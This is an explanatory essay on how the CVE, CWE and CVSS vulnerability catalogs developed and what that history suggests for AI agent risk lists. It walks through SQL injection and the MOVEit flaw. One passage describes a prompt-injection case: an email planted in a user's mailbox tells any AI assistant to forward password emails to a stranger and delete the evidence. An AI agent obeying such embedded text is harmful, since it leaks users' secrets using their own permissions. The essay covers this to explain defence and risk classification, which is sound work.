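# What the history of CVE, CWE and CVSS predicts for AI agent risk lists

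## Software flaws, AI agents and the catalogs that describe them

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), a public catalog of software flaws, has given each publicly known flaw one identifier since 1999. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) later began sorting flaws by the type of mistake that causes them, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) began rating their severity from 0 to 10. Regulators, buyers and insurers now rely on these catalogs to decide which flaws a company has to fix and who is responsible for the damage if it does not.

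Some of the same organizations have recently begun publishing lists of the risks of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools. The security nonprofit OWASP published its Top 10 for agents in December 2025, so that list has almost no track record, while the older catalogs have one of more than 25 years.

### A mistake and a flaw

Many websites have a box where a visitor types a word and the site looks it up in a database. Behind the box, a program inserts the typed word into a command written in SQL, the language that most such databases accept. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the CWE entry for this kind of mistake, works through a program that should show each user only the items that the user owns. For a user called wiley who searches for a hammer, the command would be:

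`SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'hammer'`

Now suppose wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` into the box instead. The first apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. The command now selects every item that belongs to wiley and has that name, or for which the letter a equals itself. Since that last condition is always true, the database returns everybody's items. On servers that accept several commands at once, a slightly longer string deletes the whole table.

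Programmers call this SQL injection, and prepared statements reliably prevent it. The program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, then sends the typed text separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as data, even if it looks like a command. Filtering out suspicious characters works less well, partly because real names like O'Reilly can contain them, in this case an apostrophe.

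MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities, and a vulnerability as a flaw that results from a weakness and that an attacker can use to do damage. A weakness is a type of mistake, such as inserting text typed by a user into a command, while a vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product. A program may contain the weakness but no vulnerability, for instance if no outsider's text can ever reach the line of code that contains it. A vendor patches a vulnerability once, in one product, but to get rid of a weakness it has to change how its programmers write code.

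### One flaw with a name, a class and a score

MOVEit Transfer is a program made by Progress that organizations use to send files to one another. In May and June 2023, attackers used SQL injection to break into its database, in a campaign that hit thousands of organizations, according to CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024). The flaw has a CVE identifier, a CWE weakness type and a CVSS severity score.

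The identifier CVE-2023-34362 consists of a year and a serial number. Its only use is to let everyone refer to the same flaw, and nobody can tell from it what the flaw is or how severe it is. Spain's national cybersecurity institute lists the flaw under that number in INCIBE's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023). The US government does the same in NVD's *CVE-2023-34362*, a page of the National Vulnerability Database, where the standards agency NIST adds scores, classes and product names to CVE records. An administrator who receives a warning from each can tell that both are about the same flaw.

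The MOVEit flaw belongs to the class CWE-89, SQL injection, as do flaws in many other products. GCVE's *CWE-89* counts about 28,400 records that cite this class in a database that pools vulnerability records from several sources. Classes help people answer questions that names can't, such as whether a vendor keeps making the same mistake.

The score is 9.8 out of 10, which is rated Critical (9.0 and above). Tenable's *CVE-2023-34362* (2023), a record kept by a US security company, gives the judgments behind the score as a string of codes, which a formula converts into the number. An attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no special conditions, no account and no help from a user, and can do serious damage to the secrecy, correctness and availability of the data. Under version 2 of CVSS, which uses an older formula, the same flaw scores 10.

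CVSS scores are easy to misread. They rate the severity of a flaw, and NIST states in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk." Risk also depends on who runs the product, what they keep in it and whether anyone is attacking it. For example, a flaw scored 9.8 poses no risk to a hospital that does not use the affected program.

None of the labels determines the others. A second SQL injection flaw would belong to the same class but could score much lower, for example if an attacker first needed an administrator's password.

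### Ranked lists

None of this shows a security team which flaws to fix first. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that more than 67,000 new CVE records had appeared in 2026 by mid-September, around 260 a day, and that forecasters expected 96,000 by the end of the year. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the vulnerability response branch at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said at a conference in August, "Not all vulnerabilities matter." *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (Government Executive, 2026) reports that Cerkovnik worries less about the growing number of records than about whether organizations can pick out the flaws that need attention now.

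The fourth kind of catalog is the ranked list, in which the publisher picks a few problems from a large field and puts them in order. MITRE's CWE Top 25 ranks weaknesses, and OWASP has long published a Top 10 for web applications.

| Kind of catalog | Question it answers | Example | Entry that covers the MOVEit flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Which flaw is this? | CVE | CVE-2023-34362 |
| Classes | What type of mistake caused it? | CWE | CWE-89, SQL injection |
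| Scores | How much damage could an attack do, and how easily? | CVSS | 9.8, Critical |
| Ranked lists | Which problems should people tackle first? | CWE Top 25 | SQL injection, on the 2023 list |

The table is slightly simplified. CVSS is strictly a method, and databases such as NVD hold the scores that people produce with it. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV) also helps people decide what to fix first, but it does not rank flaws. It contains only flaws that attackers are known to have used, each with a date by which US federal agencies must act. CISA added the MOVEit flaw on 2 June 2023, the day the CVE record appeared, and set a deadline of 23 June, according to GCVE's *CVE-2023-34362*.

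A good ranking does not guarantee a good result. MySQL, a widely used database, has offered prepared statements, a defense against SQL injection, since 2004, and security writers have called SQL injection "unforgivable" since at least 2007. CISA and the FBI point out that the weakness was still on the CWE Top 25 in 2023. Many programmers kept making the mistake even though the list had correctly identified it.

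### What is different about an agent

An AI agent, in the ordinary sense, is a system that chooses and carries out the steps toward a goal somebody sets. Suppose an office worker has an agent that can read their mailbox and send messages from it. When the worker asks for a summary of the week's mail, the agent calls one tool to fetch the messages, reads them, and writes the summary.

One of those messages comes from a stranger, who has included an instruction halfway down for any AI assistant to forward every email that mentions a password to a certain address, then delete the stranger's message. If the model behind the agent follows this instruction, the agent sends out the passwords using the worker's own permissions. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

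Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that an outsider supplies text that should count as data, and the system carries it out as a command. With a prepared statement, a database receives the command and the data separately, so it never has to tell them apart. A language model, by contrast, receives a worker's request and a stranger's email as text in one sequence. Developers can mark where each part came from and train the model to give the marks weight, which helps, but the model still has to distinguish commands from data correctly each time.

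Agents can also do harm without an attacker. An assistant might misunderstand a request and delete a month of correspondence. MITRE's definition of a vulnerability requires a flaw that someone can exploit, so a mistake like this has no obvious place in CVE. An agent risk list, meaning any published catalog of the ways AI agents can fail or be attacked, may cover both mistakes and attacks. The OWASP list for agents, whose entries run from ASI01 to ASI10, covers systems that "plan, act, and make decisions across complex workflows," and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 experts with helping to write it. Publishing such a list requires both drawing up the categories and choosing which ten matter most.

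### Who keeps the catalogs

Six organizations recur throughout this history.

- MITRE is a US not-for-profit company that runs six research centers for federal agencies, as MITRE describes itself. It maintains CWE, and it operates CVE under a federal contract.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Department of Commerce. It runs NVD, and it also pays MITRE to run a cybersecurity center, under a contract that MITRE (2024) announced would last until 2029.
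- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is part of the US Department of Homeland Security. It publishes KEV and is the only federal sponsor of CVE.
- FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is a nonprofit that owns CVSS. Its members are the teams that respond to attacks inside companies and governments, more than 820 of them according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Membership and conference fees supply most of its money, by the account of FIRST (2018).
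- OWASP is a nonprofit community that gives its security guidance away. Conferences brought in $3.25 million of its $4.34 million revenue in 2024, according to the OWASP Foundation's *Financial Statements and Independent Auditors' Report*.
- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has national standards bodies as its members and a secretariat in Geneva. Members' dues pay for the secretariat, and sales of the standards themselves bring in more than a third of the budget, as ISO explains.

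Federal money pays for CVE and NVD, while FIRST, OWASP and ISO rely on fees, events and sales. No publisher on the list can order the other five to adopt a name or a category. Their agent lists will converge only if the publishers choose to align them, or if customers or lawmakers push them to.

### Convergence, ossification and misdirection

Convergence means that separate lists come to share names or categories, so that a finding moves between them without loss. Cross-referencing requires only a crosswalk, a table that matches one list's entries to another's. Any two lists can have one, and it may lose a great deal of information. Suppose one list has a single entry for "agent misuses a tool," and another has separate entries for misuse that an attacker caused and misuse by honest error. The crosswalk will match the single entry to both of the others. A company with forty findings under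 the single entry would then have to reread all forty to learn how many belong under each of the other two.

A practical test is to map a finding from one catalog to another and back, and see whether it returns to the original entry. Vulnerability names pass this test. The European Union's database has its own number for the MOVEit flaw, EUVD-2023-38442, but that number matches one CVE identifier. The EU official in charge told the August conference that the database relies on CVE identifiers and does not compete with them.

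Ossification means that a list stays in use in an outdated form because contracts, tools or laws depend on it. A list that hasn't changed because nothing better exists is stable rather than ossified, and stability is often useful. CVE-2023-34362, for example, is useful only if it keeps referring to the same flaw. CVSS is a mild case of ossification. NIST adopted version 3.1 in September 2019 but kept producing version 2 scores alongside it until July 2022, stopping as CISA policies that relied on the data finished moving off the old version.

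Members of Congress proposed in 2026 to write CVE into federal law. Cerkovnik welcomed the recognition but not the prospect of detailed rules. CISA had just announced a pilot in which AI companies assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find, so CVE may need AI specialists among its leaders. Officials worry that a law fixing who may sit on CVE's boards could make it harder to add them.

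A list misdirects effort when people follow its order or scope instead of working where they would prevent the most harm. Incompleteness is a different and much more common complaint. Every short list leaves things out, which does no harm if people deal with the missing problems anyway. For example, a company's agents might lose far more data through blunders than through attacks, while the list it uses covers only attacks. If the company works through the list and then turns to the blunders, the list was incomplete. If its customers demand proof of work on each listed item, and the engineers who would have dealt with the blunders spend the year producing that proof, the list has misdirected their effort. A complete list can also misdirect effort if its items are in the wrong order. Misdirection is the hardest of the three claims to prove because it always requires a comparison with what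 the same people would otherwise have done.

### The argument from history

The case for learning about agent lists from the older catalogs is an argument by analogy, and it has four premises:

1. CVE, CWE and CVSS did converge, ossify or misdirect effort, to a degree that the historical record can establish.
2. Identifiable causes produced those outcomes, such as a single sponsor paying for a single list, or a law that set deadlines by a score.
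3. The same causes now act on the agent risk lists.
4. AI agents do not differ from ordinary software in any way that would stop those causes from having the same effects.

If all four premises hold, the agent lists should develop as the older ones did. This prediction depends mainly on the causes in the second premise. A similar format, with numbered entries and scores out of ten, isn't enough to support it, because people can copy a format without copying the conditions that made it work.

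The three outcomes also depend on the premises to different degrees. Ossification requires little more than contracts and laws that refer to a list, and those can accumulate around a list of anything. Shared names depend more on the technology, because the thing named has to stay the same. Progress Software could say exactly which versions of MOVEit had the flaw. It is much less clear that anyone can be as exact about an agent that obeys a malicious email one time and ignores it the next, and the fourth premise is weakest there.

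CVE, CWE and CVSS are closer to one precedent than three, because the same few organizations built and used them, often on the same records. They are also catalogs that lasted, so a history based on them will tend to overstate how often such catalogs last.

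## CVE: one shared name for each flaw

In the late 1990s MITRE protected its own network with security tools from several vendors. Some were scanners, which probe machines for known flaws, and others watched network traffic for signs of attack. Each tool came with its own list of flaws. MITRE's staff wanted to combine the results in one database, but found that the lists had no names in common.

*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) compares how three sources described a 1991 flaw in the Network File System (NFS), which lets one computer use files stored on another. An attacker who guessed a file handle, the token that stands for a file, could access files without permission. The vendor ISS listed the flaw as `nfs-guess`. The CyberCop scanner had an "NFS file handle guessing check." CERT, the incident response center at Carnegie Mellon University, covered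 it along with several other flaws in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches." Someone who knew NFS had to read all three descriptions to work out that they referred to the same flaw.

Counting flaws was just as hard. CyberCop ran 13 checks for NFS problems and referred users to the same six CERT advisories for each check. The ISS database had 20 entries on NFS, and the firm INFILSEC's database had four. Nobody could tell how many NFS flaws existed, or whether ISS knew of more than INFILSEC or had only split the same flaws into more entries.

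### A list without categories

One remedy would be a crosswalk between every pair of databases. That takes n(n − 1)/2 crosswalks for n databases, or 45 for ten and 1,225 for fifty, and people have to revise them whenever a database changes. Mann and Christey instead proposed a public list to which each database would link its entries, so ten databases would need only ten crosswalks.

Matching scanners through a public list loses some precision. Suppose two scanners each distinguish the same two variants of a flaw, but the public list has one entry for both. A direct crosswalk would match each variant in one scanner to the same variant in the other, while the public list shows only that all four scanner entries belong together. Mann and Christey accepted this loss because nobody was maintaining the direct crosswalks anyway.

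They also expected that entries would rarely match one to one, and they defined three ways two entries could be related: the entries can be equal, one can include the other, or they can merely overlap. The CERT advisory, for example, includes the file handle flaw among others. Equality and inclusion carry over between databases: if CyberCop's entry equals an entry on the public list, and the CERT advisory includes that entry, then the advisory also includes CyberCop's, without a direct comparison. Overlap does not carry over, because two entries that both overlap with a third may have nothing in common. Mapping an entry to another catalog and back is sure to return the original only when the two entries are equal.

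Other researchers were trying to classify vulnerabilities at the time but had not agreed on a scheme. Mann and Christey argued that a plain list could be made without one. In chemistry, Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, about 80 years before Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table appeared in 1869. In between, chemists could compare their work because they agreed on the elements' names, and those comparisons arguably made the table possible.

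For similar reasons they wanted each entry to hold only a unique name and a short description. Any further field would give people something else to disagree about. MITRE had learned this when it tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected. A complete record would have required testing each flaw against every version with every combination of patches. That was far too much work, so MITRE gave up on recording the operating system precisely.

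Mann and Christey still had to decide how finely to divide flaws. Luckily, most existing tools had ended up at about the same level of detail, so the two adopted it. That level was finer than "buffer overflow," a type of mistake in which a program writes more data than the memory reserved for it can hold, and coarser than the individual faults in a program's code.

The remaining problem was ownership, because some of the most complete databases belonged to companies that restricted copying. The paper concluded that a shared list would have to be free and might need a single neutral authority to settle conflicts among competing interests.

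### From 321 entries to a purchasing requirement

By 28 April 1999 MITRE had compiled a draft of 663 entries from sources including scanners, a database and a well-known hacker site. An Editorial Board, which had 19 members at first, began voting on them in May. Competing tool vendors sat on the Board with academics and CERT, and MITRE opened the Board's discussions to the public.

*The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) explains that the Board started with the flaws that almost everyone would accept. The rest caused arguments. For example, many organizations ran finger, a service that gives out information about a machine's users, without worrying about it, while others considered it a serious breach of policy. The Board adopted a second word, "exposure," for a condition that is not a vulnerability in itself but could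 help an attacker, and this is the E in CVE. Bad configurations were even harder to handle, because there were dozens or hundreds of well-known accounts without passwords, and a separate entry for each would have made the list unmanageable.

When MITRE released the list in September 1999, it had 321 entries, fewer than half as many as the draft. The CVE numbers were useful almost at once. By linking two scanners to the draft, MITRE could show that one covered 30 percent of its entries and the other 41 percent, a comparison that had previously taken enormous effort. Vendors adopted CVE years before a large customer required it. By December 2000, 29 organizations had declared 43 products compatible with CVE, according to the CVE Program's *History*. NIST recommended in 2002 that federal agencies use the names, and in June 2004 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs networks for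 the US military, began to require products that used them.

Baker and colleagues credited much of the progress to CVE's narrow scope. They called it "a dictionary, not a database," and admitted that leaving out categories and other details made the list much less useful by itself. Administrators had to look elsewhere for a flaw's severity, the affected products and the fix, and NIST took on much of the work of supplying these when it built NVD on top of the list.

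Brian Martin, a longtime critic of CVE, disputes some of the credit it gets. Writing as Jericho in *"The History of CVE" and A Couple of Objections*, he points out that people had kept vulnerability databases since 1973, when one covered the operating system Multics, and that many scanners check for only about a third of the flaws in CVE. Both objections are fair, but CVE still lets people who use different tools and databases refer to the same flaw.

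### When one bug gets two numbers

Each flaw can have a unique name only if people agree on what counts as one flaw, and that definition has changed. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed deciding how many numbers to issue by whether flaws are "independently fixable" instead of by their type. That test is now central to the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 25 August.

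Flaws that can be fixed independently should get separate CVE numbers. Suppose a shop's software builds SQL commands from typed text on both its search page and its login page. If programmers can fix one page without fixing the other, the software has two flaws, which should get two numbers. If both pages call the same faulty routine, one fix repairs both, so there is only one flaw. Two mistakes also share a number when one occurs only as a result of the other.

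A flaw in shared code gets one CVE number, however many products contain the code. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, is CVE-2014-0160. When vendors each write their own code to follow a common standard, every faulty program gets its own number if there is a safe way to follow the standard. If there isn't, the fault is in the standard and one number covers all the programs.

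Often nobody is sure how many CVE numbers to issue. Analysts should issue one number if they can't tell whether two problems can be fixed independently, and two if they can't tell whether two products share the faulty code. An analyst with the source code may therefore count differently from one without it. When a repair is incomplete, analysts may issue a new number for the remaining flaw or keep the old one. They can also merge or split numbers later.

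The CVE Program does not apply new rules to old records, so CVE totals since 1999 combine records created under different definitions of a flaw. The definitions also take a lot of work to maintain. The program began its last full rewrite of the rules in mid-2022, and its Board voted on the result in April 2024.

### Vendors as numbering authorities

In 1999 the Board voted on each entry, and a new flaw had a provisional number beginning with CAN, for "candidate", until the Board accepted it. No committee could vote on 260 flaws a day, so the program now relies on CVE Numbering Authorities, organizations that may assign numbers and publish records within an agreed scope. Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. Others are open-source projects, researchers, national response teams and firms that pay outsiders to report bugs.

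The authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor, gets the first chance to number a flaw. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines to number it, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, that organization has to get another authority to assign a number within a further 72 hours. The procedure is weaker for a flaw that is still secret. If the vendor replies that no vulnerability exists, the researcher has to open a formal dispute.

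This gives a vendor good reasons to take part. The vendor can have the number ready on the day it releases a patch, it writes the official description, and it decides first whether a report describes one flaw or several. If customers compare products by their CVE totals, the vendor also has a reason to keep the count low, while a researcher who wants credit has a reason to raise it.

The program has some protections against vendors that abuse their position. A vendor must tell the person who reported a flaw which number it received, and it loses its right of first refusal if it offers no way to request a number without agreeing to restrictive terms. Other authorities should accept a vendor's finding that a flaw exists, but no similar rule covers its denials. An authority that still cannot decide after an honest effort should issue a number. This keeps disputes from blocking the list but adds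 more records.

### What a total measures

People compare products by their vulnerability totals, and in 2013 two people who maintained rival databases criticized the practice together. Christey worked on CVE at MITRE, and Martin represented the Open Security Foundation, the organization behind the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB). In *Buying Into the Bias*, Christey and Martin (2013) wrote that vulnerability statistics mostly rest on data that the people using them don't understand, and that companies use the results to justify their security budgets.

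They named four kinds of bias:

- Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine and which announcements a database's staff have time to read.
- Publication bias comes from what researchers and databases decide to publish.
- Abstraction bias comes from how finely a database divides flaws. The same ten flaws may have one number in one database and ten in another.
- Measurement bias comes from mistakes in analyzing a flaw or judging its severity.

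A few people can change CVE totals. In August 2008, a single researcher using simple methods caused a spike in symlink flaws, in which an attacker misuses a file that points to another file. From 2012, two researchers concentrated on one product, and its total jumped. Another researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, began keeping them private for a new business, so a later fall in the published number would not have meant the systems had become safer.

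Christey and Martin gave examples of distortions but did not estimate their overall size, so their paper doesn't show that every trend in the data is false. It does show that a total depends on how much people search for flaws as well as on how many flaws exist. Submissions rose 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and CISA attributes some of the pressure to AI tools that speed up discovery, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that software got worse.

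### The contract scare of 2025

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its federal contract to run CVE was about to lapse. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay up but that it would add no new flaws to the list after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). Yosry Barsoum of MITRE predicted that a lapse would damage national databases, security tools, incident response and critical infrastructure. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension lasted 11 months.

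CISA later said there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue." Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) links the episode to a purge of contracts at CISA and to the later proposal to write CVE into law. On either account, a contract problem at one agency came within hours of stopping new entries in a list that security teams use worldwide. MITRE was the neutral keeper that Mann and Christey had asked for, but it had a single source of funding.

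Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025) reports that members of CVE's Board announced a nonprofit that could take over the list. CISA objected that private organizations have conflicts of interest and would put shareholder value before national security. This objection is weaker against a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a middle course, in which the US government would lead the move to a global catalog that other countries help fund and run.

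The immediate danger to funding has passed. CSO reported that board members heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond that month. The people in charge are still changing, however. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that Lindsey Cerkovnik was leaving for another job.

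### Rivals that kept CVE's numbers

OSVDB was the most serious public alternative to CVE until it closed in 2016. It had its own numbers and its own criteria for what to list. Newer European projects have taken a different approach.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, runs the EUVD, the European vulnerability database that links its own numbers to CVE's. In Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog*, Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA says that a service this important should not depend on a "single point of failure." ENISA has nevertheless sought more influence inside the CVE Program, where it is becoming one of the top-level organizations that supervise numbering authorities.

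GCVE, which Luxembourg's incident response center CIRCL started in April 2025, departs further from CVE because its participants can issue numbers without asking a central body for a block of them. But its designers reserved the prefix 0 for existing CVE numbers, so the MOVEit flaw is GCVE-0-2023-34362. More than 25 years of advisories, tools and contracts refer to CVE numbers, so it's easier for anyone starting a new list to include those numbers than to replace them. This convergence on CVE numbers is strong, and it has survived distrust of the organization that pays for the list.

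### NIST stops analyzing every flaw

NIST adds scores and product details to CVE records, which it calls enrichment. This work grew with the list, and in early 2024 NIST fell behind. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear the backlog. NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to analyze every record, and reported that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year before.

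Since 15 April 2026 NIST has given priority to flaws listed in KEV, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a US executive order defines as critical, such as operating systems, web browsers and backup tools. NIST still lists the rest but marks them "lowest priority." It also moved the backlog of records published before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to request an analysis of a particular flaw, and NIST will do it if it has the resources.

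These criteria make sense for a US agency with a fixed staff, but less so for, for example, a foreign hospital whose specialist software no federal office uses. NIST concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. In April, it also stopped routinely adding its own severity score as a second opinion on flaws already scored by the numbering authority, which is often the vendor.

The 96,000 records forecast for 2026 are more than twice as many as NIST enriched in its best year. In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on modernizing the database (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*). CVE has kept up better because many numbering authorities share the work of naming flaws, while NIST's analysts did the enrichment centrally.

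### CISA's "Quality Era"

On 22 September 2026 CISA published a plan to move CVE from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era." *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the plan covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. CISA suggests measures such as the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often authorities have to correct a record after publication, but it sets no targets or deadlines for them.

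The specialists interviewed in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly liked the plan's aims but doubted the plan itself. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already calculate many of the suggested measures but does not publish them. Without current figures, nobody outside the program will be able to tell whether quality has improved. The CVE Consumer Working Group is still drafting its own measures, which start from the tasks that people use the records for (*CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework*).

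Tom Alrich made a more specific objection, telling Starks that a growing share of new CVE records contain no machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Alrich leads an OWASP group that works on identifiers for commercial software, so this is partly an argument for the group's own project. Every record must name at least one product, but a scanner that compares names written in ordinary words with the programs on a machine will miss some matches. One record might give a program's full name, and another an abbreviation or the name of a company that has since sold the program.

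NIST used to make up for this by adding standard product lists, but since April it has done so only for some flaws. MITRE's staff had the same problem in 1999, when they tried to record which operating systems each flaw affected. They could leave that information out because CVE only had to show when entries in two databases described the same flaw. Companies now expect to use the records to identify automatically which of their machines need repair, and that requires shared names for products too.

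## CWE: classes of weakness and the lists that rank them

Mann and Christey left categories out of CVE because researchers could not agree on any. Two people can use the same name for a flaw while disagreeing about everything else, but to classify it they have to agree on what went wrong, and in many flaws several things went wrong at once.

### The first taxonomies

In the 1970s, the RISOS project sorted operating system flaws into seven categories, and the Protection Analysis project divided flaws into four types and ten narrower categories. The Protection Analysis researchers wanted to find flaws automatically. According to *A Software Flaw Taxonomy*, they sketched algorithms for this, but the code analysis technology of the time was not good enough to make them work.

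Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, classified each flaw by how it got into the system, when it got in, and which part it was in. They hoped that, as people added flaws to the collection, it would show which parts of a system and which stages of its life produce the most flaws. Designers could then take more care there, and people assessing a finished system would know where to look first.

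Counting flaws in this way works only if each flaw belongs to one class. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) wanted to classify vulnerabilities the way biologists classify animals. Biologists put each animal in one group at each level, from kingdom to species, and always put animals of the same kind in the same groups. Bishop and Bailey wanted this partly because a count of the flaws in each class suggests where to concentrate effort. They showed that each of two flaws could go in several classes under RISOS, Protection Analysis and a later scheme by Taimur Aslam, depending on the classifier's viewpoint and how abstractly the classifier described the flaw.

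The finger service, for example, reserved 512 bytes of memory for each request and never checked the request's length. In 1988 the Internet worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, sent it a request of 536 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote the address of the next instruction to run, so the machine jumped to the worm's own instructions, which were in the request.

A programmer who maintained the finger service would say that it failed to check its input, which RISOS called incomplete parameter validation. An operating system designer could reply that a machine should never run bytes that arrived as data, and that the system failed to enforce this limit. RISOS called that a violable prohibition or limit. The administrator of an infected machine might blame the decision to let any stranger on the network send requests, which fits the RISOS category of inadequate identification,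 authentication or authorization. All three descriptions are correct, and each suggests a repair that would have stopped this attack.

The level of detail also changes the answer. A very specific description is that the program called `gets`, a C function that reads a line of any length. A more general one is that the program wrote past the end of its memory. An even more general one is that a machine ran an outsider's data as instructions, which puts the flaw in the same class as SQL injection.

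### From PLOVER to CWE

MITRE had been sorting CVE's flaws into rough groups since 1999. The groups were good enough for running the list, but MITRE found them too coarse to describe what code-checking tools could detect. In 2005, it began to rework them as part of a NIST project on evaluating such tools.

Steve Christey built *PLOVER*, the Preliminary List Of Vulnerability Examples for Researchers (Christey, 2006), from real flaws instead of a theory. This working document sorts more than 1,400 flaws, each with its CVE number, into 290 types.

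Much of the document is about why the existing vocabulary did not work. "Buffer overflow" could refer to a mistake in the code, to the overlong input an attacker sends, or to the damage that follows. "Denial of service" described only a consequence, which dozens of mistakes can produce. Researchers often reported what they saw without finding its cause. For example, someone who sent a program the number −1 and watched it crash might report an integer overflow when the program had mistaken a negative number for a huge positive one. Christey therefore gave separate names to the weakness in the product, the attacker's manipulation and the consequence.

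He also described "multi-factor" vulnerabilities, which need several conditions at once. In a symlink attack, the attacker must be able to write to a directory that the victim's program uses, guess the name of a file there, and act in the gap between two of the program's steps. Most programming languages made this easier by offering no safe way to create temporary files. Removing one factor usually removes the vulnerability. Christey observed that such flaws could fit two or more categories and recommended them as tests for any classification scheme. This problem is close to Bishop and Bailey's objection, and he did not claim to have solved it.

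The first public draft of CWE appeared on 15 March 2006, according to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, and the list got its own website that September. PLOVER supplied much of the content, but MITRE also merged in several competing taxonomies. A slide by MITRE (2007) shows schemes from the security companies Secure Software, Cigital and Fortify, from a Microsoft author and from OWASP feeding into one dictionary.

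CWE achieved a kind of convergence by absorbing other lists. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the work, and tool makers and their customers wanted the result. Martin, Barnum and Christey (2007) wrote that more and more organizations wanted assurance that the software they acquired was free of known types of weakness. Buyers cannot compare two tools that claim to check for such weaknesses unless both use the same list of types.

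### Levels and views

CWE dealt with the question of how detailed its entries should be by including several linked levels. MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance* defines four, which from top to bottom are pillar, class, base and variant. The levels differ in how many aspects of a weakness an entry specifies. MITRE's *SFP Secondary Cluster* (2014), one of CWE's entries for groups of related weaknesses, lists the possible aspects as behavior, property, technology, language and resource.

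| Level | Aspects an entry specifies | A memory example | An injection example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | One or two, very abstractly | CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime | CWE-707, improper neutralization |
| Class | Usually two | CWE-119, operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer | CWE-74, injection |
| Base | Two or three | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | CWE-89, SQL injection |
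| Variant | Three to five | CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow | CWE-564, SQL injection through Hibernate |

MITRE advises people to label flaws at the base or variant level, the more specific levels of CWE, whenever they can. A programmer can learn almost nothing about what to change from the label "improper neutralization", but can see from "SQL injection" that prepared statements are a likely fix.

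A weakness in CWE may have more than one parent, and users can choose among several "views," which arrange the entries for different purposes. Version 1.0, released in September 2008, had one view for software developers and another for researchers. NVD's analysts use a third, View-1003, which contains only 130 weaknesses.

The online guide Risk Based Prioritization repeats a warning from MITRE's documentation that two people who take different paths through the developers' view may pick different entries for the same flaw. To track trends, MITRE went back to giving each entry a single place in a 2023 view that divides all entries among 22 categories. The categories can therefore be added up, but an analyst still has to choose the right entry for each flaw first.

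MITRE extended CWE to hardware in 2020, and CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that entries can now state which aspects of a weakness they specify, and that a new relation, "Overlaps," links weaknesses that partly coincide without either including the other. Mann and Christey had defined the same relation between database entries in 1999. MITRE also renamed its "categories" as "groupings" because people had long confused them with classes.

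Some of these changes would break software that reads the catalog, so MITRE released version 4.21 on the same day, with parallel content in the old format, and plans to keep publishing both formats for now. The format has ossified slightly, though the content changes several times a year.

### How consistently people assign classes

An analyst at NVD often chooses the CWE entry for a CVE record, but increasingly the numbering authority that publishes the record does. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) reports a large audit of these labels, which differed much more in precision than in correctness. The share that matched the evidence exactly varied by about 70 percentage points between the organizations that issued the records, while the share that contradicted the evidence stayed within a narrow range.

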